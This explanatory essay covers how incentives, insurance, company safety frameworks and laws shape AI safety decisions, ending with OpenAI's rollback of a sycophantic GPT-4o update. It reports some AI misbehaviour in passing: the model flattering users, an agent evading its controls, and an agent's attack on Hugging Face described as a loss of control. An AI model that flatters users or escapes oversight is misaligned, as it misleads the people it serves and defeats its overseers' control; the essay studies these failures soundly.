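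The risk of going out of business can add to the pressure to ship. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a company can fail because its profits are too low or because an accident bankrupts it. A company that mainly fears an accident may take more care than society needs, while one that mainly fears low profits cuts back on care. An AI start-up that loses money every month and has to keep growing to satisfy its investors is probably more worried about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Trout also cites studies that associate financial distress with less safe products or more workplace injuries, although other problems at these companies may cause both the distress and the poor safety.

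Rivals can copy safety research. If a company spends $30 million on a method that would save it and each of two competitors $20 million, the three save $60 million between them, but the company that paid for it loses $10 million. So it has a good reason to wait for somebody else to do the research.

However, competition doesn't always make companies less careful. In a review of the economic literature, Trout finds that when products are close substitutes, companies may compete by making them safer, and can spend more on safety than is worthwhile. This supports Amodei's "race to the top", at least for dangers that buyers can see and that affect them. It is much less reassuring about rare disasters that would mainly hurt other people.

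### How liability, insurance and measurement could help

Better measurement could change what engineers do. In the earlier example, if a manager noticed safety work 40% of the time instead of 20%, an hour of it would earn 1.2 credits, more than an hour of feature work. A company could record the flaws each team finds before launch, or review near misses and credit whoever prevented the harm. But the teachers' problem would return. If engineers get credit for every flaw they report, some will report many trivial flaws instead of working on a difficult one.

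Liability deals with the external cost. If a court could make the company in the example pay for the whole $10 billion harm, and the company had the money, waiting would cost it $20 million and save it $50 million, so it would delay the release out of financial self-interest.

If the company didn't have the money to pay for a disaster, insurance could help by, in effect, charging it for the risk in advance. Suppose it had to insure against the full $10 billion. At a 1% chance of harm, a fair premium would be $100 million, and after the delay it would fall to $50 million. The company would save $50 million by waiting, just as society does.

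The company wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance its own expected loss is only $10 million, so it would be paying $100 million mostly to protect other people. Trout therefore thinks governments would have to make such insurance compulsory. The insurer must also be able to see how careful the company is. If the premium is $100 million whether or not the company waits, waiting saves the company nothing. The company then has even less reason to delay than it had without insurance, an effect economists call moral hazard.

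Trout proposes requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the cover. It could inspect companies, refuse cover to reckless ones and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, much as American car insurers support a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Because the insurer would have no stake in which developer won the race, it could impose the same minimum precautions on all of them. Trout expects these conditions to do more to counter competitive pressure than premiums would, because being first may be worth more to a company than the extra premium costs.

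Insurers don't always make their customers safer. Trout acknowledges that some have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged companies to fill in checklists and hide information rather than prevent harm. The largest total cover a company can buy seems to be about $20 billion, and nobody can insure against human extinction. Trout's employer insures AI. It didn't fund the research, but would presumably benefit if more developers had to buy cover.

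A condition in an insurance policy could affect an engineer more directly than the premium does. If the insurer won't cover a release until someone tests the model for a particular danger, the test becomes part of the launch, and her manager will notice whether she has done it. She may then get full credit for work he used to overlook, though probably only for the tests the insurer requires.

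## The case for formal safety governance

Supporters of formal safety governance think that people who gain from a launch shouldn't have the final say on whether it is safe. A release gate or a safety threshold only helps if somebody will enforce it when the launch date is close. A product manager with a revenue target or a chief executive trying to beat a rival has an incentive not to.

### Robinson's complaint about OpenAI

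In October 2026, David Robinson's Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* explained why he had just resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its main policy on catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

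OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said this had worked well for chatbots but was not nearly careful enough for agents that act in the world. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may do its damage before anybody can withdraw it.

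One argument for formal safety governance is that AI companies should work more like a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. If each check misses one fault in ten, three independent checks would together miss only one in a thousand. But if the same manager signs off all three the night before a launch, they may well fail together, and the company would again miss nearly one in ten. The checks therefore need reviewers who don't share the same deadline.

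In an essay quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, Robinson wrote that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wrote that before they build much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved. In the interview, he added that governments could make redundancy an expectation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is working more with outside evaluators.

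The essay supports formal governance only indirectly. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that Robinson attacked the company's culture, not its rules. He had helped write those rules, and he lost confidence in the company while they were in force. This could mean that written policies achieve little unless people take them seriously, or that a company shouldn't write, apply and overrule its own policies. His comparisons with aviation and nuclear power fit the second reading better, since governments regulate both.

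### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release. He compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. The testers could work for a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety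 incidents in the four areas.

Anthropic thought such rules were premature in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real danger. Amodei thinks the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have changed this.

He would limit the government's power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism, because officials could otherwise use a safety test to punish a company they disliked. But the four risks exclude most of the harm that ordinary products do. A chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user or recommends a dangerous dose of medicine could pass all four tests.

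Anthropic has an interest in this proposal, because a company that already tests its models carefully loses less if its rivals have to do the same. OpenAI now makes a similar argument. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it proposed in November 2026 that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind. In the earlier example of two competitors, each could gain $50 million by breaking a promise to wait, so a fine of more than $50 million would remove the incentive to break it.

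### How OpenAI makes a formal decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each risk category has two safety thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

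Suppose OpenAI has a new model that may have reached its High capability threshold for cybersecurity. Staff first decide which test scores would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold, then run automated tests. They test a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and they give it the best available tools. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.

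The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews this report. It can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as an attack by human experts.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that these work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones.

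The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision. He can reject the group's advice or accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI gives its reviewers a formal role but leaves the authority with the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Its leadership also appoints the reviewers to one-year terms, so a reviewer who objects too often may not be reappointed. The board is the only body inside the company that can overrule the chief executive, and when it removed him in 2023, he soon returned.

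Under the framework, any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. A product engineer could find out this way that the reviewers had advised against a launch. Employees can also report a suspected breach.

OpenAI hadn't finished the rules for Critical models when it published this version of its framework. It said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity.

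OpenAI also wants more checks before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally each document would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers write. The team would have to show why the run was safe enough, whereas normally a reviewer has to find a reason to stop it. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the rules. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

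Outside evaluators are also getting more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will study OpenAI's models from inside the company, with possible access to training data, source code and the engineers responsible. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A critical public report could embarrass OpenAI into fixing a problem, but under the framework the company's leadership would still decide whether to launch.

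### How Anthropic decides, and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic has two safety policies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy California's SB 53 and other regulations (Anthropic, 2026). The law obliges Anthropic to follow the framework, but the company can change its voluntary promise when it likes.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy as version 3.0. Its staff measure models against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Each threshold has matching requirements for security and release. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the threats, its safeguards, and whether it should continue developing and releasing its models. The board receives the report, and independent outsiders can review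 it.

Anthropic still makes the decision itself. It tries to insulate the board from commercial pressure through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees also receive the Risk Reports and can elect directors, eventually a majority of them. They could choose directors who give more weight to a serious risk, but electing new directors would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Employees can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy.

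In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

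The old pledge to pause was valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did. Under the new policy, Anthropic is least likely to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. But the old pledge may never have been very credible. A company that was losing customers during a pause could rewrite its policy, and Anthropic rewrote its policy without having paused.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but one reckless company could still lead several careful ones to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

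### What the law requires

A company can't exempt itself from a law because a rival has caught up. But the laws now in force mostly require companies to disclose what they do and let them decide whether to release a model.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets deadlines for reporting incidents (15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger) and requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. A company may change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a company that earns billions.

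SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes safety specialists but may not include an engineer who builds a shopping feature and notices an agent evading its controls. The engineer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is part of what the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted.

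New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state's general labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a product engineer may be better protected in New York than in California.

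Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026 with Anthropic's support. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, an approach he no longer considers enough.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. The developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives these deadlines for a first report:

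- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to people's health or rights, property or the environment.

The Code also asks companies to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they aren't limited to safety specialists. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

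The law seems to have widened the range of risks that companies formally assess. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. But OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026), and that framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Anthropic also assesses harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, although its voluntary policy has no threshold for that risk.

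Governments can also go to court after an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety.

### How formal governance compares with product incentives

| | Product incentives | Formal safety governance |
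|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A complaint, a lost sale or bad publicity | A test score, a planned release or a reportable incident |
| Speed | Hours or days for a visible fault, but perhaps never for a hidden one | Hours for an automated test, but weeks or months for a full review |
| Who decides | Engineers, product managers and their bosses | Usually the chief executive, on the advice of reviewers |
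| Risks covered | Harm that customers notice and can punish | Risks on an agreed list, mostly rare and severe |
| Enforcement | Lost revenue, extra work and damage to careers | A blocked release, a fine or a lawsuit |
| Typical failure | The team ships because waiting earns it nothing | Reviewers approve the paperwork and miss a danger that isn't on the list |

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update later in the same month as its current Preparedness Framework. The framework covers small model updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but sycophancy isn't one of its tracked categories. OpenAI could therefore have followed the framework fully and still released the update. Users reported the problem within days. But they are unlikely to report that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because they may never ask it to.

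### The objections to central review

Central review can be very slow. Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators. By his account, AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A regulator that worked at the speed of a drug agency would approve models long after they were obsolete. Amodei wants faster drug regulation and stricter AI regulation, and it isn't obvious that one government can do both.

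Reviewers also know less about the product than the people who built it. An engineer may know that an agent can open a shared folder of passwords, while the reviewer knows only what is in the report. If the team leaves the folder out of the report, by accident or to avoid delaying the launch, an independent reviewer may approve the release without knowing about the risk.

Review can become a formality when reviewers have too much work. Suppose product teams propose 40 changes a week, and the reviewers have time to examine 30 properly. After 13 weeks, 130 changes are waiting. The company could hire more reviewers or make the teams wait. It could also tell the reviewers to spend a quarter less time on each change. That would stop the queue from growing, but the reviews would be less thorough, and managers would not see the difference.

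Giving a regulator authority over safety doesn't help much if the regulator delegates it back to the companies it oversees. Even aviation, which advocates of more regulation often cite, has had this problem. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, partly because they know the aircraft best. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised the conflicts of interest in this system.

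Formal governance works better if reviewers concentrate on a few dangerous decisions. OpenAI uses automated tests for most releases, reserves deeper studies for the difficult cases and reuses safeguards it has already tested. This saves time, but it relies on the automated tests to detect the difficult cases.

### Meta gives product teams more authority

Meta moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Its specialists in privacy and integrity (the company's term for work on problems like violent content and misinformation) had reviewed product changes for risk, and a change generally couldn't go out without their approval. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

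Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. An AI system usually responds at once with the risks it has found and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself checks that it has met these requirements before launching. Human review is no longer part of every launch, but the team can request it.

Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and would automate only low-risk ones, keeping human experts for new or complicated problems. It also said it audits the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

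Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy or give them a reason to prioritise it. He thought automation could help, but warned that some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed important problems. Box-ticking is the usual complaint about central review, but it can also happen when product teams assess themselves. A former executive said that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create more risk.

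Whether Meta's approach is worse depends on how well the questionnaire identifies the risky projects. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Hurried reviewers who look at every change catch half of the flaws, or 10. If the questionnaire is used to select only 100 changes for review, the reviewers have ten times as long for each and catch 90% of the flaws in that group. They catch 13 or 14 if the group includes 15 of the flawed changes, but only about seven if it includes eight. The group has to include at least 12 of the 20 for the questionnaire to be an improvement, and the people filling it in have an incentive to avoid review because they want to launch.

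Meta didn't apply the same arrangement everywhere. According to NPR, an internal announcement said Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the EU, where the law is stricter.

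## What product managers and engineers are rewarded for

Zvika Krieger complained that Meta doesn't judge its product managers and engineers mainly on privacy. Researchers have questioned several thousand people who work on AI products, and many describe something similar at their own companies.

### How often safety work loses priority

Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies that questioned or observed people in industry. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they stopped finding anything new. This gave them 161 papers published up to August 2025. They read them all without using generative AI and grouped the findings by theme.

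More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give responsible AI (RAI) work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Managers tend to put software engineers and data scientists on the core model first, which leaves few people to test it for bias. Product teams set the timetable, so the staff who check for fairness or privacy problems may only have time for a superficial test. Some of them take on work well beyond their own jobs to fill the gaps, and burn out. Start-ups find RAI work even harder because they are struggling to survive and may have no dedicated RAI staff.

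The 120 are papers, not companies, and a paper can mention the problem without measuring how common it is. Researchers also tend to interview people who care about responsible AI, who are the most likely to notice when it loses out to other priorities. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but the finding is not flattering to their employer.

### Promotions and performance reviews

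For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whom did some responsible AI (RAI) work. Eleven did it as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most commonly said their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. Performance reviews didn't count RAI work, so volunteers had trouble explaining at review time what they had achieved.

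In several cases, a company created a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model headed for release. Some of the volunteers had risked their careers to protect the company. Interviewees also said their employers rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anybody needed them. An engineer who prevents harm by removing a feature would get little reward under that system, even if removing it was the best decision.

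Many companies have since created paid RAI posts, but this doesn't necessarily change what product teams are rewarded for. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products. One product manager, whom the researchers call Jae, said "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae wanted a promotion but couldn't get one without a launch. Other interviewees described a trade-off between results their companies measured, such as launches and growth, and harm that might happen later.

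Jae's complaint is very similar to what Rakova and colleagues heard in 2019. This suggests that the new posts haven't solved the problem, although the two groups of researchers interviewed different people at different companies, so they didn't measure a trend.

However, rewards may not be the biggest obstacle. In the survey, 37% of respondents said that a lack of incentives made it harder for them or their team to use generative AI responsibly, while 77% said that they weren't clear what responsible use would look like. These figures need some caution. In the same list of challenges, 27% ticked "none", and since 77% and 27% add up to more than 100%, at least a few people must have given contradictory answers. But the gap between 37% and 77% is large. If a company started paying bonuses for responsible AI, many of its teams still wouldn't know which tests to run.

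Many product managers also assumed that somebody else was dealing with ethical concerns. One said that so many teams had to approve a product before launch that he trusted his colleagues to have checked. Engineers and ethics specialists had told earlier researchers that product managers were the gatekeepers who decided whether an ethical concern got any time. The product managers saw themselves more as guardrails. They upheld the standards that senior managers had set, and thought those managers made the difficult decisions. An engineer who is worried about a feature may therefore rely on her product manager to act, while the product manager relies on senior managers who may never hear about the concern.

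About 80% of the survey's respondents said they had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly. The most common step, taken by 47%, was considering and protecting data privacy. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had tested one by attacking it. A product manager can keep customer data out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but an audit needs money, staff and time before the launch.

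Smith and colleagues found that people who reported clear incentives were more likely to have done audits and bias tests. They found no statistically significant link between incentives and protecting privacy or being open about data and models. This is roughly what one would expect if people take easy precautions out of habit or conscience, but need a reward or an instruction to take ones that require more work.

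In the study's largest reported effect, the odds of attack testing were 14 times higher at companies with a generative AI policy. A ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in how likely people were to do the testing. If 5% did it without a policy, multiplying their odds by 14 would raise the share to a little over 40%, about eight times as many. That is still a large difference, but the policy may not have caused it, since companies that already attack their own models are also likely to write policies. The same respondents also reported both the conditions and their own behaviour, which people tend to describe generously.

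### Known problems that companies shipped anyway

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies and negotiated with product teams. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, when product teams were racing to add generative AI to their products. Some interviewees at different companies said that staff had already known about problems that dominated the news after a release, but that fixing them hadn't been a priority. Ahlawat and colleagues attribute this to "several" participants but cite only two, so it is evidence that companies sometimes leave known problems unfixed, not that they usually do.

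Sometimes the explanation was that the product team and the ethics staff wanted different things. In other cases, the company thought it would learn more by watching people use the product than by taking further precautions before release. One interviewee agreed with a decision to market a new technology as very experimental, because users would then expect it to make mistakes. A company that ships a known flaw may therefore have weighed the risk and accepted it, much as OpenAI does when it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards later. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company did this or just didn't want to miss its launch date.

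The ethics staff usually had no power to insist. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one applied scientist joined a high-priority launch three months before the release date and heard, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered this ability an exciting selling point and kept it, but accepted tighter limits on other parts of the system.

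Short planning cycles made slow repairs especially hard to complete. Product teams typically planned between two weeks and three months ahead, while some repairs, such as collecting better training data, take much longer. A team that has to finish something this quarter will repeatedly postpone such repairs or choose a quick patch instead. One company, for example, added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of some important new products, and the list broke other systems at the company.

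Ethics staff were much better at getting problems measured than at getting them fixed. One team added a fairness metric to its company's A/B testing platform, but then struggled to get engineers to act on it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, employees neglect work that their managers can't see, so a new measure should help, but only if someone's bonus, promotion or launch depends on it.

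Many of the ethics staff thought product managers should make the final decision, because somebody has to weigh a risk against cost and usefulness. This is reasonable, but giving product managers that authority makes their own rewards even more important.

### The arguments that persuade managers

Deng and colleagues found four main ways practitioners try to win support for responsible AI work. They appeal to profit and reputation, to customer demand, and to regulation, and they try to reduce the effort the work takes. Nobody has measured how much each approach affects what a company does.

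Reducing effort helps because a weak reward may be enough for an easy task. An engineer who gets almost no reward for running a bias test might still run it if it takes ten minutes and appears in the tool she already uses. But some of the most thorough methods are difficult to simplify that much. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about borrowing methods from safety engineering. In one of these methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, engineers list everything a system does and every way each function could fail. They score each failure by how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

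If an AI assistant had 40 functions and each could fail in five ways, the team would need 200 sets of scores and might have to revise them whenever the model changed. Rismani and colleagues concluded that such methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be difficult to adopt because the industry moves so fast.

In interviews from 2019, Rakova and colleagues heard that terrible press coverage was among the most common reasons for a company to act. Some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. However, several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed warn that companies persuaded by concern for their reputation may do only what improves their image.

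Customer demand is a more immediate incentive. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, work on explaining how models reach their answers gained support once customers visibly wanted it. This is good evidence for Daniela Amodei's view that buyers can make companies more careful, though it only covers problems that buyers ask about.

Legal requirements may be the most persuasive argument for safety work. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Deng and colleagues write that companies sometimes create responsible AI roles and write policies because they expect regulation. A law can therefore help an engineer long before anyone enforces it, because it gives her a reason that her manager will accept.

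A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that it was virtually impossible to get a problem fixed if it posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product. Some staff said that as their teams took on more compliance work, they had too few resources for other projects, such as giving users more control. Harm to small groups was also hard to fix, because product teams judged a project partly by how many users it would affect. A fix that helped 5,000 people out of 50 million would barely change any metric the team reports.

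Ethics staff had more power during a crisis, when companies let them make changes quickly and sometimes kept those changes afterward. This sets a poor incentive for product teams, because someone who publicly repairs a scandal may get more credit than someone who quietly prevented one.

### How far the evidence goes

Most of these studies concern fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Most of the research in the review examined older kinds of AI that make predictions rather than generate text or carry out tasks, and only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems. Smith and colleagues surveyed people in manufacturing, retail and finance as well as technology, and many of them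 were probably using models that other companies had built.

The rewards for preventing other kinds of harm could be stronger. A biased loan model can turn people down for years without the lender noticing, but if an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain the same day. An engineer may therefore get credit for preventing the deletion but none for preventing the bias. But a frontier developer afraid of losing a race could reward shipping even more than an ordinary technology company does. The interviews also took place before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed what managers ask about in performance reviews.

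Responsible AI (RAI) staff have an obvious reason to think that their companies undervalue RAI work, just as Jan Leike had a reason to think that his team deserved more computing power. The interviews with product managers are especially useful because product managers are often the people who turn RAI staff down, and they too said that their companies reward shipping. But Smith and colleagues found some of their interviewees through earlier ones, and people who volunteer for an hour-long interview about RAI are probably more interested in it than most. Google also funded the study.

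These studies also don't show how much the problem is specific to RAI. An engineer might give a very similar account of ordinary software testing, which also takes time and has little to show when it succeeds. None of the studies compared the products of teams that reward safety work with those of similar teams that don't. They are strong evidence that many people believe shipping is what gets them promoted, but much weaker evidence that a new promotion policy would make the products safer.

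### Attempts to change the rewards

Documentation is one of the few cases where companies seem to have changed what they reward and kept the work going. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that nobody recorded how a model had been built or tested, partly because they had no incentive to. Two later studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe firms that began to judge employees partly on good documentation. But documentation is unusually easy to reward, because a manager can open the file and check it. Other practitioners worried that writing it would become a formality, with no effect on what the team released.

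Some ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues tried sharing a target with a product team. If both teams have to reduce the number of harmful answers by the end of the quarter, the product team can't ignore the problem without missing its own goal. Interviewees said shared targets made cooperation more consistent.

Companies also made ethics reviews a compulsory part of a release, which didn't require a new promotion policy. At first the reviews were optional, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. Once leaders required them, teams knew the review was coming and had to think about possible harm earlier.

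In 2024 Microsoft decided to make security part of every employee's performance review and a factor in its executives' pay. This is the closest precedent for rewarding AI safety, because security work also consists largely of preventing incidents, and nobody sees the incidents that were prevented.

The two halves of the policy should work differently. Executives set budgets and launch dates, and the product managers in the study by Smith and colleagues thought people at that level made the difficult decisions. An executive who could lose part of her bonus has a reason to give a team another month. Her example may also matter, since one product manager said clear commitment from leaders frees everyone else to raise concerns. The performance review affects the engineer directly by giving her somewhere to record work that the volunteers of 2019 couldn't fit into their own reviews.

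But a review can easily be too weak. Suppose security decides 10% of a $20,000 bonus. If managers can't tell who prevented a breach, they will probably give almost everyone a similar mark. An engineer who spends a month looking for flaws then earns about the same $2,000 as a colleague who only completed the compulsory training, so she would do better to spend the month on a feature. The incentive is stronger if her manager can check something specific, such as whether she fixed a known flaw by the agreed date. But she may then neglect the flaws nobody has found yet, which is the same problem as with teachers and test scores.

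It is hard to know how well such a policy works. Microsoft applied it to every employee, so there is no comparison group, and the number of breaches also depends on the number and skill of attackers. A company could measure the effect by introducing the policy in half of its divisions first and comparing how quickly each half fixed known flaws.

AI companies could do the same for safety. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 wanted their employers to include responsible AI in product teams' targets, and a few said it helped when employers rewarded people for teaching colleagues about it or taking risks for the public good. The research doesn't cover whether frontier developers now promote product engineers for safety work. When Anthropic moved product engineers to security and related work in 2026, their work changed temporarily, but an engineer who spends three months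 repairing another team's systems may return without having launched anything. If promotions depend only on launches, her colleagues will notice, and fewer of them will volunteer next time.

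## What safety incidents have cost companies

A safety incident can take up engineers' time, drive away customers, lead to damages in court or, if a regulator steps in, end the company's right to sell the product. If managers mainly reward launches, as many practitioners say, a bad release has to do the company serious harm before it changes what product teams do. The known cases range from a few days of embarrassment to the end of a business.

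### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, although there is little sign that the update cost it money. The update had improved the measures the company was watching.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. The changes in April 2025 included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model flatter users. An engineer could therefore have tested her own change properly and still contributed to the failure.

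OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the expert testers didn't specifically flag it, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers felt uneasy about it, and it chose to launch. A manager who delayed the update would have given up a visible, measured gain and could have defended the decision only by citing the testers' impressions.

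ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT‑4o became sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the worst of the problem lasted less than a week. The fix was unusually easy because the previous model still existed and users had been happy with it.

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison called this post "relatively thin", and the commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* was harsher. Three days later OpenAI published a much fuller account. Bad publicity may have contributed to this, though the company might have been planning a longer version anyway.

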